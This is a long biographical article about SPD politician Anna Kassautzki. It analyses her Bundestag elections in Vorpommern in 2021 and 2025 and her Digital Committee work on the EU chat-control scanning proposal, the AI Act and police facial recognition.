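# Anna Kassautzki: Member of the Bundestag for Vorpommern and of its Digital Committee, 2021–2025

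## Education, party work and the constituency won in 2021 and lost in 2025

Anna Katharina Kassautzki (born 25 December 1993 in Heidelberg) is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which led the federal government from 2021 to 2025. She sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2021 to March 2025 and worked mainly on digital policy and agriculture. In 2021, aged 27, she won the constituency on the Baltic coast that Angela Merkel had held since 1990, with slightly less than a quarter of the vote. She came third there in 2025, aged 31, and left parliament.

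Voters in a Bundestag election have two votes. The first vote goes to a candidate in one of 299 constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes comes first, even without a majority. A seat won this way is called a direct mandate. The second vote goes to a party's list of candidates in the voter's state, and the second votes decide how many seats each party has overall. Parties fill the seats left after their direct mandates by working down their lists, so politicians who lose their constituency may still enter parliament, as the English-language news site The Local explained after the 2021 election.

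Comparing the two votes also helps show how much personal support a candidate has. If a candidate has more first votes than the party has second votes in the same constituency, some people voted for the candidate but not the party. This measure is rough because some parties have a list but no local candidate, and supporters of small parties often give their first vote to someone with a better chance of winning. It is still the best evidence available of how much Kassautzki's two results depended on her rather than her party.

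### Studies, first jobs and the SPD

Kassautzki grew up in western Germany and belonged to an anti-fascist group as a teenager, according to The National's *Angela Merkel's seat since 1990 falls to candidate born in 1993* (2021). She studied at the University of Passau in Bavaria, then moved to Greifswald, near the Baltic, for a master's degree in politics. The federal returning officer's register of candidates for 2025, *Lists for individual Länder of parties*, gives her profession as *Staatswissenschaftlerin*, a graduate in the study of the state, which combines political science with law and economics.

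She joined the SPD in 2014, when she was 20, though The National gives her age as 19, which would mean 2013. In 2016 she joined ver.di, the large service-sector union. Before her election she worked at a university in Greifswald and on the staff of an SPD politician from the area. In the Bundestag she belonged to the Parliamentary Left, the organised left wing of the SPD's parliamentary group.

Kassautzki's career before her election was short by the standards of the seat she won. She had been in the party for seven years, had come to the region as a student, and had worked for a politician but was not a nationally known one herself.

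### The 2021 contest

Constituency 15 is called Vorpommern-Rügen – Vorpommern-Greifswald I. It covers the whole district of Vorpommern-Rügen, including the port of Stralsund and the island of Rügen, and since 2013 has also included Greifswald and some villages around it. About 294,000 people lived there in 2019. Merkel, of the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU), won it in eight consecutive elections, from 1990, the first after German reunification, to 2017. Her share of the vote never fell below 37.3 per cent and reached 56.2 per cent in 2013.

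Merkel did not stand again in 2021. The CDU nominated Georg Günther, born in 1988, who holds the degree used to train German tax officials. Merkel made a farewell tour of the area in the week before the vote. On 26 September Kassautzki won with 40,429 first votes (24.3 per cent) to Günther's 33,903 (20.4 per cent). Leif-Erik Holm of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came third with 19.9 per cent, 878 votes behind Günther. Kerstin Kassner of the Left party had 13.7 per cent.

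Local media called Kassautzki "Merkel's heir", although she came from a rival party. She thanked her supporters and promised "socially responsible policies for the people". On the train to Berlin she described herself, in The National's translation, as "tired, but at the same time totally hyped and excited". Günther called the race a fair competition among democrats and said he would carry on in local politics.

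The Local wrote that she had beaten him soundly. That seems too strong for a lead of 3.9 points, with three candidates within five points of one another. No one had ever won the constituency with such a small share. The share needed to win had fallen since 2005, when the SPD's Peter van Slooten took 25.3 per cent, a point more than Kassautzki, and lost to Merkel by 16 points, within older boundaries that left out Greifswald. The SPD vote in 2021 was high only compared with the party's recent results there. In 2017 its candidate, Sonja Steffen, had come fourth with 11.6 per cent.

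Tropper and Young (2021), in *SPD candidate wins Merkel's seat*, a report for the broadcaster DW, argued that Merkel's absence decided the seat. In their view, the CDU had lost its main driving force, and the effect was plainest in her own constituency. The size of this effect can be estimated from the two votes.

| Election | SPD first / second votes | CDU first / second votes | AfD first / second votes |
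|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.6% / 12.2% | 44.0% / 32.9% | 19.2% / 19.6% |
| 2021 | 24.3% / 25.1% | 20.4% / 18.6% | 19.9% / 18.9% |
| 2025 | 14.6% / 10.3% | 21.2% / 17.7% | 37.3% / 35.5% |

Merkel ran 11.1 points ahead of her party's list in 2017, while Günther ran only 1.8 points ahead of it in 2021. Of the 23.6 points that the CDU lost on the first vote, about 9 were therefore due to the loss of Merkel's personal following and about 14 to the party's general decline. If the CDU had still fallen to 18.6 per cent on the second vote but had a candidate with Merkel's 11-point bonus, that candidate would have had nearly 30 per cent and would probably have held the seat. This estimate is crude because some of the extra votes would have come from Kassautzki, but that would only have worsened her position. Tropper and Young appear to be right about the seat, even though most of the CDU's loss had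 other causes.

Kassautzki ran slightly behind her party. The SPD list won 41,583 second votes in the constituency, 1,154 more than her first-vote total. The party's 25.1 per cent share there was very close to the 25.7 per cent it won across Germany under Olaf Scholz, who became chancellor that December.

The SPD won all six constituencies in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern that day and, led by the state's premier Manuela Schwesig, also won the state election held at the same time. Some of the six constituency winners were young. Reem Alabali-Radovan, born in 1990, won Schwerin, and Erik von Malottki, a trade unionist born in 1986 who had also taken his master's degree at Greifswald, unseated the CDU's Philipp Amthor in the constituency to the south. But Frank Junge, born in 1967, won too, and so did Katrin Zschau, born in 1976, who had been in the SPD for only three years. The winners were so different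 that the party's success owed little to any one of them and can't be explained by youth.

Elsewhere in Germany, Social Democrats also won the constituencies of prominent CDU politicians, including defence minister Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, economy minister Peter Altmaier and Merkel's chief of staff, Helge Braun. Across the east, the CDU fell to third place, behind the SPD and the AfD. Sven Schulze, who led the CDU in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, called the result there a catastrophe.

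Kassautzki's candidacy still mattered. The top three were so close that a weak candidate could have lost the seat, and she kept nearly all of her party's vote in a place where the SPD had been fourth. But she entered parliament with a fragile mandate, because three in four voters had chosen somebody else and her lead depended on a national mood that could change.

Her term began on 26 October 2021, when the new Bundestag first met. Some reference works date it from election day, a month earlier, but under Germany's constitution the old Bundestag stays in office until the new one meets, so Merkel represented the constituency until then.

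### The 2025 contest

The next election was due in September 2025. Scholz's coalition of SPD, Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) broke apart in November 2024, and Scholz lost a vote of confidence in December. On 27 December the federal president dissolved the Bundestag and set the election for 23 February 2025, according to the state's statistics office, Statistisches Amt Mecklenburg-Vorpommern.

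Kassautzki stood again in constituency 15, and the SPD also placed her fifth on its state list, behind Alabali-Radovan, Junge, Zschau and von Malottki. Those four had also won constituencies in 2021, as had Johannes Arlt, who stood again in his constituency without a place on the list. All six of the SPD's sitting constituency members in the state were therefore defending their seats, and the list could return only some of them if they lost.

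She faced Günther again. The AfD had a new candidate, Dario Seifert, an office administrator born in 1994 and the only one of the three main contenders younger than her. *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Wahl zum Deutschen Bundestag* (2025), published in the state's official gazette, Amtsblatt für Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, lists the final result as 68,848 first votes for Seifert (37.3 per cent), 39,237 for Günther (21.2 per cent) and 26,885 for Kassautzki (14.6 per cent), out of 184,664 valid votes. Hennis Herbst of the Left was close behind her with 24,633.

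Seifert won more votes than Günther and Kassautzki combined, and more than twice as many as Holm had won for the AfD in 2021. Turnout rose from 70.1 to 78.6 per cent, adding about 18,500 valid first votes, while Kassautzki's total fell by about 13,500, a third of her 2021 vote. Even if she had kept all her votes from 2021, when 24 per cent was enough to win a three-way race, she would have finished slightly ahead of Günther and more than 28,000 votes behind Seifert.

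The national swing explains much of this. Across Germany, the SPD fell from 25.7 to 16.4 per cent, its worst result in a federal election since the war, and from 206 seats to 120. In Kassautzki's constituency, the party's second vote fell further, by almost 15 points, from 25.1 to 10.3 per cent. Her own share fell by just under 10 points, which was close to the party's national loss and much smaller than its local one.

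Kassautzki was ahead of her party's list for the first time, by 7,735 votes, the largest such surplus of any candidate in the constituency. The totals do not show where these extra votes came from. Some may have been a reward for her three years as the local member, but an unusual number of first votes were also available from supporters of other parties. The Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), a new party that had split from the Left, took 18,773 second votes in the constituency but had no candidate there, so its voters had to give their first vote to another party or waste it. The Greens' Claudia Müller finished 2,401 votes below the Green list, and some of those voters may have moved to Kassautzki in the hope of stopping the AfD.

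A comparison with the SPD's other candidates in the state, who had the same BSW voters to draw on, is more telling.

| SPD candidate in 2025 | Constituency | First votes | SPD second votes | Candidate's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Arlt | 17, Mecklenburgische Seenplatte II | 31,000 | 18,161 | 12,839 |
| Frank Junge | 13, Ludwigslust-Parchim II | 34,657 | 23,010 | 11,647 |
| Reem Alabali-Radovan | 12, Schwerin | 34,100 | 24,693 | 9,407 |
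| Anna Kassautzki | 15, Vorpommern-Rügen | 26,885 | 19,150 | 7,735 |
| Erik von Malottki | 16, Mecklenburgische Seenplatte I | 22,871 | 16,305 | 6,566 |
| Katrin Zschau | 14, Rostock | 30,034 | 25,368 | 4,666 |

All six SPD candidates ran ahead of the party, and Kassautzki's lead over it was the fourth largest. Her lead was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the SPD's candidates across the state. She may well have built up a personal vote since 2021, but not an exceptional one for a sitting member, and her party's list was weaker in her constituency than in four of the other five. Arlt, who had the largest lead over the party, still lost by more than 34,000 votes. A local member probably could not have closed a gap of that size in three years.

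The AfD came first in all six constituencies but received only five direct mandates because of a 2023 reform of the electoral law. Until then, every constituency winner had received a seat, and the Bundestag grew to make room for the extra members. The reform fixed its size at 630. A party's constituency winners in a state now get only as many seats as its second votes cover, and if there are more winners than seats, those with the lowest vote shares go without. In Rostock, the AfD's Steffi Burmeister came first with under 27 per cent, the lowest winning share in the state, and did not enter the Bundestag, so no one holds a direct mandate for Rostock.

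The SPD's second votes earned it two seats in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. None of its candidates had won a constituency there, so both seats went to the top two names on its list, Alabali-Radovan and Junge. Kassautzki was three places too low on the list to get a seat. Her only realistic way back to the Bundestag had been to win her constituency, because constituency winners receive a party's seats before list candidates do.

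Günther, who had now lost the constituency twice, won a seat from third place on the CDU list because the party had three seats to fill in the state and no constituency winners. Müller, who had taken 4.9 per cent in the same contest, returned from first place on the Greens' list. Three of Kassautzki's opponents in constituency 15 therefore sit in the Bundestag elected in 2025, one by direct mandate and two by list.

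Kassautzki's membership ended on 25 March 2025, when the newly elected Bundestag held its first sitting. She had served for just under three years and five months.

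## Committee posts and the proposal to scan private messages

Kassautzki sat on the Bundestag's committees for digital affairs and agriculture. She was a full member of the Digital Committee, and the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025), an extract from the minutes of 29 January, still lists her there eight weeks before her term ended. Her digital committee work is easiest to follow on chat control, the critics' name for a European Commission plan to make online services search private messages for child sexual abuse material.

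### What her posts allowed her to do

Bundestag committees prepare the decisions of the full chamber. For each bill or motion, one committee takes the lead and others advise it. Committees may also choose subjects themselves and call in ministry officials to answer questions. In March 2023 the Digital Committee had 34 full members from the parliamentary groups. Ten were Social Democrats, and the three governing parties together had 19. A member could decide little alone but could press officials for answers and influence their parliamentary group's position on a subject.

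The Digital Committee's sessions are normally closed. On 1 March 2023 Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked the committee to admit the public for a whole session, and the majority refused, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023). But the Bundestag later published the transcript. On the main item, a state secretary spoke for five minutes, and each group then had four minutes for its questions and the answers.

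One member usually takes a group's whole speaking slot, so the slots are a fair guide to which member handled which subject. Johannes Schätzl spoke for the SPD that afternoon on a plan to make large online platforms help pay for telecoms networks. Jens Zimmermann, the group's digital policy spokesman, took the slot on hatred of Israel in social networks on 8 November 2023. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records that Kassautzki chaired that session because the committee's chair, the Green Tabea Rößner, was taking part remotely. At the committee's public hearing on chat control, Kassautzki had the SPD's first slot and Carmen Wegge, a guest from the interior committee, had the second. Kassautzki was therefore the SPD's speaker from the Digital Committee on the subject that day, but the group's interior specialists were also involved in it.

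From 2022 she also held posts outside the committees. She was on the advisory board of the Foundation for Data Protection, which the federal government set up, and was an alternate on the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency and the board of trustees of the Magnus Hirschfeld Foundation. The Network Agency regulates telecoms, post, energy and railways, and in late 2023 it was preparing to supervise online platforms as well. Politicians on such a board receive information and can advise the agency, but they cannot give it orders. She also belonged to the Parliamentary Left, a wing of the SPD group that has no formal powers in committee.

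### How the scanning would work

The Commission published its proposal on 11 May 2022. EU law generally forbids companies to read their customers' electronic messages, but a temporary exception from 2021 let them scan voluntarily for abuse material. The Commission wanted to make scanning mandatory under certain conditions.

A provider would first have to assess how likely abusers were to use its service, and then take steps to reduce the risk. If those steps fell short, the authorities could obtain a detection order requiring the provider to search its users' content. The provider would report suspicious content to a new EU Centre, which would pass on the reports it thought well founded to Europol or national police. The legal scholar Tuchtfeld (2022) pointed out that the draft left open whether people or software would check the reports at the Centre. An order would apply to a service rather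 than a suspect, so the search could cover everyone who used it.

Providers would have to look for known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, meaning an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes. Martin Steinebach of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology had worked on detectors for all three. He told the 2023 hearing that the draft treated them alike although some were far harder to detect than others, according to the Bundestag's transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023).

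Known images are the easiest to detect. Software reduces each picture to a hash, a short string of data that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already classified. "Robust" hashes still match after someone has resized or compressed the picture. Steinebach said the 99.9 per cent accuracy that supporters sometimes quoted was realistic for this method but not for the other two.

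New images have no stored fingerprint, so a provider needs an AI classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Steinebach put the average error rate at about 10 per cent. He mentioned a system built with the Brazilian police that found 84 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones. For grooming, where software has to interpret a conversation, published error rates were 10 to 20 per cent. These figures date from early 2023, and AI has become much better at interpreting context since then.

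Even a good detector would flag mostly innocent messages at this scale, because nearly all messages are innocent. Suppose that people send a billion messages a day, 10,000 of which contain abuse material or grooming, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 9,000 real cases and raise almost 10 million false alarms, so only about one flagged message in 1,100 would be real. Elina Eickstädt, a spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, used the figures of a billion messages and 1 per cent at the hearing. The 10,000 and the 90 per cent are assumptions. At the Brazilian system's rates, the detector would find 8,400 real cases and raise some 50 million false alarms a day.

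A provider can set its detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more real cases. Steinebach warned that cutting false alarms to one in a thousand might leave a system that found only one or two real cases in a thousand. That would be hardly better than picking messages at random, so he probably meant the figures as an illustration, not a measurement. He also expected that someone who looks at legal pornography featuring young adults, or photographs children's birthday parties, would set off far more false alarms than someone who photographs landscapes.

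Detection is also a problem for services with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal and WhatsApp, because only the sender and the recipient can read a message and the provider cannot search it. The draft did not prescribe a technology, but an encrypted service could obey a detection order only by checking messages on the user's own device before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. This leaves the encryption intact but makes it largely pointless, since software on the phone has already scanned the message and can report it. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, told the hearing that client-side scanning would also give attackers another way in.

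### The hearing of 1 March 2023

A public hearing lets a committee question outside experts on the record, but it ends without a vote and has no binding effect. Two weeks before this hearing, the parliamentary groups agreed a joint list of questions, which the Bundestag (2023) published, and the experts replied in writing before the session. Each of the seven experts first spoke for five minutes. Every group then had two five-minute slots, which had to cover both its questions and the experts' answers. In the first round, the groups took their turns in order of size. The session lasted just under two hours, and the Bundestag broadcast it.

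Kassautzki opened the questioning because the SPD was the largest group. She first asked Eickstädt about a comparison that she said came up repeatedly, especially at the European level, between the plan and virus scanners, which already search people's devices for harmful programs. Eickstädt rejected the comparison, saying that a virus scanner works in its user's interest and the user decides what happens to anything it finds, whereas anything found by client-side scanning would go to someone else. She also dismissed a similar argument about link previews in messaging apps, because an app can load a preview from the link without scanning the conversation.

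She asked her second question to Joachim Türk of the Kinderschutzbund, Germany's child protection association: which measures that respect basic rights would do most for children? Türk said investigators should keep scanning the public internet for known files, because matching works almost perfectly there and new material usually turns up near old. He also wanted platforms to have stronger duties to assess risks, prevent abuse and give children help that is easy to reach. He thought chat control punished customers for their providers' failings.

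She then asked Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, whether the plan resembled what police may already do offline, and how investigations based on a general risk differ from those based on a specific suspicion. Kelber saw no resemblance. He said a detection order would expose the data and messages of all of a service's users, including voice messages, and that nobody had examined whether less intrusive measures would be enough. Data protection authorities would have a say when a provider chose its technology but not once it was running, and he said his office had more powers than that over the intelligence services. He did not directly address the distinction between risk and suspicion, but his point about all users implies that the search would come before any suspicion.

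These questions bring out the plan's weaknesses well, and the first almost invites a no. But Kassautzki did not state her own view at the hearing. Her choice of which experts to question reveals little about it either. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP remarked later in the session that none of the experts had spoken in favour of the draft, so any member would have had to question a critic.

The critics disagreed about what should replace the proposal. Markus Hartmann, who heads the cybercrime prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, thought it acceptable for providers to match hashes on their own servers. He rejected client-side scanning and the use of AI to establish an initial suspicion, although his office had worked with AI since 2017 and found it very good at checking existing suspicions. He said encryption was a serious obstacle in relatively few of his cases because most offenders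 did not use it. Felix Reda of the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group, went further, arguing that searching the content of private messages without suspicion violated the core of the right to privacy, whether or not the messages were encrypted, and that the EU's Court of Justice would strike the law down.

Reda also advised the Bundestag to adopt a formal opinion against chat control, which he argued would bring a blocking minority of member states within reach. Under Article 23 of the German constitution, the government must take such opinions into account when it negotiates on EU proposals.

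### The case for a duty to scan

No expert at the hearing defended the draft, but Hartmann's evidence supported part of the case for scanning. He said that most of these offences take place on the ordinary internet, through messengers, chat platforms and file hosts, and that a great many German investigations begin with reports from outside Europe. Facebook's parent company had supplied almost 95 per cent of reports in 2020. If it stopped scanning or encrypted everything, most of these leads could disappear, and a voluntary system can't prevent that.

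Supporters have since made the same point. In March 2026, with the temporary exception about to expire, the Christian Democrats' interior spokesman Alexander Throm predicted that tips to the police would fall drastically and blamed the Social Democrats for blocking an extension, according to osna.fm's *Union Urges SPD to Extend EU‑Backed Voluntary Chat Monitoring to Protect Children*. The Chinese-language digest *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) lists further arguments. Spain's negotiators pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The Commission said that legal uncertainty kept some providers from scanning across the whole EU, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, defended matching known images as effective and compatible with privacy.

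These arguments are strong for hash matching, which Hartmann and Türk were also willing to use, at least in places, but weaker for the other two searches. Teresa Widlok of the liberal digital policy association LOAD told the hearing that the draft said it would uncover new victims but did not estimate how many, so no one could weigh the gain against the intrusion. Türk added that most scanning hits in Germany led to cases about distributing images, almost half of them with minors as suspects, and that hits led much less often to the people who commit the abuse.

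### The SPD group and the SPD's interior minister

Three of Kassautzki's colleagues had set out the group's position in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press statement *Sexuellen Missbrauch ohne Beschränkung der Kommunikationsfreiheit wirksam bekämpfen* (2022), issued the day the Commission published its plan. Sebastian Hartmann, the interior spokesman, welcomed the initiative and promised to protect confidential communication. Sonja Eichwede, who spoke on legal policy, called for more prevention and better-equipped investigators, and opposed breaking or bypassing end-to-end encryption. Zimmermann said that the coalition agreement had ruled out measures to scan private communication and that the group expected the government to negotiate on that basis.

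The interior ministry, led by the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser, was slower to commit itself. According to a parliamentary question of August 2022 (Bundestag, 2022), Faeser at first seemed open to the idea and then became sceptical. In June 2022 the government sent the Commission 61 questions, many of them pointed. Reuter and Meister, journalists at the digital rights site Netzpolitik, published the list and contrasted open criticism from the FDP and the Greens with the ambivalence of Faeser and the SPD.

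Jennissen (2025), in *Sicherheitsrisiko Innenministerium*, wrote that the ministry wavered for years while both coalition partners wanted to vote no, until Faeser distanced herself in 2024 from the version then before the member states. That is broadly right but leaves out an earlier step. By the March 2023 hearing, Eickstädt had seen a leaked ministry paper that accepted the need to protect encrypted messages, and Reda thought the government had agreed to reject client-side scanning. The scanning of unencrypted messages was still an open question. Zimmermann read the coalition agreement as excluding that too, so the SPD group's stated line was stricter than the SPD minister's.

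Kassautzki's questions fit the group's line better than the ministry's. She asked for measures that respect basic rights, close to what Eichwede and Zimmermann had called for. She asked Kelber about searches without suspicion in general, not only about encryption. Her coalition partners were more outspoken. In June 2024 the Greens and the FDP started an open letter urging European governments to protect encryption and privacy. Khan, a Green member of the Bundestag, did not name the SPD among its initiators.

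### The proposal up to December 2026

The European Parliament adopted its position in autumn 2023, rejecting mass scanning and accepting detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two years longer to agree on theirs. Germany's vote mattered a great deal there because a qualified majority requires states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, which is hard to reach without Germany, the largest member.

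Kassautzki had left the Bundestag by October 2025, when Germany's new coalition of Christian Democrats and SPD refused to support a Danish draft. "Unprovoked chat monitoring must be taboo in a constitutional state", the SPD justice minister Stefanie Hubig said, according to heise online's *Minister of Justice*. EU member states then agreed on a weaker text on 26 November, without debate, according to the Austrian government's reply to its parliament (2026). The new text dropped the duty to scan, but critics quoted in Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) feared that it would still push companies into scanning "voluntarily".

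The argument has since moved to that voluntary scanning. The temporary exception lapsed in spring 2026, and the EU renewed it in July. The new version runs until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Council and the Commission want to make the exception permanent, while Parliament's negotiators want to replace it with compulsory searches of particular suspects. Meister (2026) documented this dispute from leaked papers in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. A sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

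By November the two sides were still far apart. At least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's team insisted that companies look only for known material, only in the accounts of named users, and only with a judge's permission. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings in this half of the year, considered bypassing the negotiators and going directly to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

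The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, which seemed to rule out client-side scanning, but that is now less certain. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that a leaked Irish text would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices. Nearly 600 scientists had just appealed to the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, published on the site of a leading opponent.

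The split within the German government has continued since the coalition in which Kassautzki served ended, though the Christian Democrats now run the interior ministry. Campaigners say the ministry supports voluntary scanning without suspicion, and they have asked Hubig to make the government vote against it. The member states' ambassadors discussed the Irish plan on 2 December. The next round of talks with Parliament is due on 8 December, and if it fails, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

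## The EU AI Act and facial recognition

While chat control stalled, the EU completed a much larger digital law, the AI Act, in 2024. Kassautzki played little visible part in the Digital Committee's work on it, and other Social Democrats asked the SPD group's questions. Her clearest act in this field came in October 2024, when she was the only one of the SPD's ten full members of the committee to vote against the coalition's security package, which would have let federal police search the internet for faces.

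### What the Act left to Germany

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and its obligations depend on how risky a use is. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their weaknesses in harmful ways. For high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, the provider must test and document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most other AI systems are subject to few obligations or none. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises.

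The Act applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments could add to it only where it allows them to. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's AI policy unit, told the committee that member states may restrict how people use AI but not which AI products companies may sell, because restricting sales would break up the single market.

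Germany had four main decisions to make. It had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. It could allow police some exceptions to the ban on live remote biometric identification, the identification of people in public at a distance, by face, gait or voice, as cameras record them. It could set stricter rules than the Act's for later identification, when police search recordings after the event. It could also give employees more protection when employers use AI.

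The Act allows live identification only for a few police purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and only if national law provides for it. If Germany passed no such law, the ban on live identification would have no exceptions. The Act classifies later identification as high-risk but does not ban it, so a complete ban would have to come from German law.

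### One authority or many

The committee held its public hearing on these choices on 15 May 2024, six days before the member states gave the Act their final approval. The eight experts and Groß gave their advice before the government had presented a bill to implement it.

They spent most of their time on which authority should supervise AI. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, had heard at an earlier session that Germany already had 200 or 300 bodies checking the safety of products from toys to chemicals. Robert Kilian, who runs the testing company CertifAI, wanted to give the job to an existing federal agency such as the Federal Network Agency. He pointed to data protection, which Germany's 16 states largely enforce separately. Company founders had told him that the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were much more demanding than those in Munich or Baden-Württemberg.

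Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations also leaned towards the Network Agency, because she wanted one office to handle people's complaints from start to finish. Lajla Fetic, an AI governance specialist, favoured a central federal body too, but would have left banking and medical devices to the regulators that already knew them. She thought a new agency would take too long to build. Only Glauner argued against a single AI authority, saying that AI in farming and AI in mechanical engineering call for different expertise. He also thought the Act itself unnecessary.

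David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, then warned that one popular compromise, a federal AI centre working with the states' sectoral authorities, would be unlawful because it was "impermissible mixed administration". The German constitution assigns the execution of a law to either the federation or the states and generally forbids them to share it, so that it is clear who is responsible. He said the Bundestag could therefore create a federal authority without the states or leave supervision to the states' existing bodies.

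This was awkward for Kilian, who had just proposed a federal task force to make the state authorities interpret the Act in the same way. Roth-Isigkeit saw hardly any alternative to a federal authority and thought an ordinary federal law could establish one. He acknowledged that a colleague, Mario Martini, considered a treaty with the states necessary. Martini thought a federal AI authority would inevitably end up supervising the states' own use of AI. Roth-Isigkeit disagreed, since most of the Act's duties fall on the companies that provide AI systems. He suggested leaving the states to advise companies and run test environments.

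### Startups and employees

Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association wanted as few national rules as possible. Most founders aim at the whole European market, she said, and differing national interpretations would hold them back. She did not want a startup's first five employees working on compliance. Her main hope was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. She asked that companies be allowed to enter with all their projects instead of applying for each one. Glauner cautioned that a sandbox does not lower the Act's requirements, although the authority can choose not to impose fines.

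Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation, by contrast, wanted national rules, at least for the workplace. He proposed requiring employers to assess an AI system's effects with their staff before introducing it, including whose job would change and what the system would monitor. He said management often consulted works councils only after making its decision. He wanted the duties to depend on how the system was used, since image recognition on a production line affects employees less than AI in the personnel department. The unions had not yet finished drafting their legal text.

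These two demands conflict less than they seem to. Büttner-Thiel's concern about a patchwork applied most strongly to product rules, which the Act already prevents member states from adding. A German rule on consulting staff would burden the employer who uses a system more than the startup that builds it, though it might slow the startup's sales.

### The call for a complete ban on facial recognition in public

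Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, asked the Bundestag for a ban without exceptions on biometric identification in public. He argued that people need to be anonymous in public to use other rights, such as the right to demonstrate, and that the presence of the equipment alone could deter them from using those rights.

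Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked him why later identification was as harmful as live identification. He replied that the Act did not define how much time must pass before identification counts as "later", so police could get round the live ban by waiting. Searching recordings could also reveal more than a live match, because investigators can trace a person's behaviour over time, and it would give authorities a reason to keep footage longer. These are good reasons for strict limits on later searches, but weaker reasons for treating live and later identification alike, since a search of one crime scene's footage need not involve scanning every passer-by in a city.

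Ehrig wanted the ban to cover private companies as well. Vieth-Ditlmann thought data protection law already stopped shops and petrol stations from identifying their customers in this way, but that Germany should make this explicit. Roth-Isigkeit said the Bundestag could do so in the Federal Data Protection Act.

A federal ban was harder to apply to public bodies. Roth-Isigkeit agreed with AlgorithmWatch that German police had no valid legal basis for remote biometric identification at the time. But the states are responsible for preventing danger, so each could create one in its own police law, within the limits of the Act and the constitution. A federal ban might therefore not bind state police. He suggested using federal power over criminal law instead, which he called a somewhat creative solution.

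### Who spoke for the SPD

Parsa Marvi opened the questioning for the SPD. He asked Fetic which tasks a central authority should take on and how it could draw on researchers and civil society. Armand Zorn, second for the group, asked Suchy about protection at work and Groß about the AI Office, which was to have about 100 staff. Kassautzki appears in the transcript only in the list of committee members.

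Marvi had also spoken for the SPD when the full chamber debated the Act on 13 October 2023. He called for promoting AI's potential while handling it responsibly, and named disinformation and discrimination among the risks, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). That record does not mention Kassautzki. Neither record contains a statement by her on AI risk, safety or control, and web searches found none.

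### The security package of October 2024

The coalition parties promised in 2021 to work for a European ban on biometric recognition in public. In August 2024 a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen, and the coalition responded with two bills on weapons, asylum and counter-terrorism. One of the bills contained only measures that did not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/13413*.

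The package would have allowed the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to compare biometric data, such as a suspect's face, with publicly available material on the internet. Software for this turns a face into a set of numbers and looks for photographs with similar numbers. In a written statement published by the Bundestag, an expert noted that the draft ruled out searches of live images and live video but not of live voice recordings, which the expert took for a drafting error. In another statement to the Bundestag, the federal data protection commissioner described a related power that would let the asylum office compare its photographs of foreigners with material on the internet.

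Such searches differ from the cameras that dominated the May hearing, but they raise a separate problem under the AI Act. A face can be found quickly among billions of pictures only if someone has already collected and indexed them. Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes do this, and European data protection authorities consider it illegal. The Act bans the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. In 2025 the Bundestag's research service examined how far that ban and the Act's high-risk rules apply to such searches.

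Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other groups attacked the plan as a "police super-database", according to Netzpolitik's index page *Schlagwort*. The page also noted unrest among the Social Democrats and Greens.

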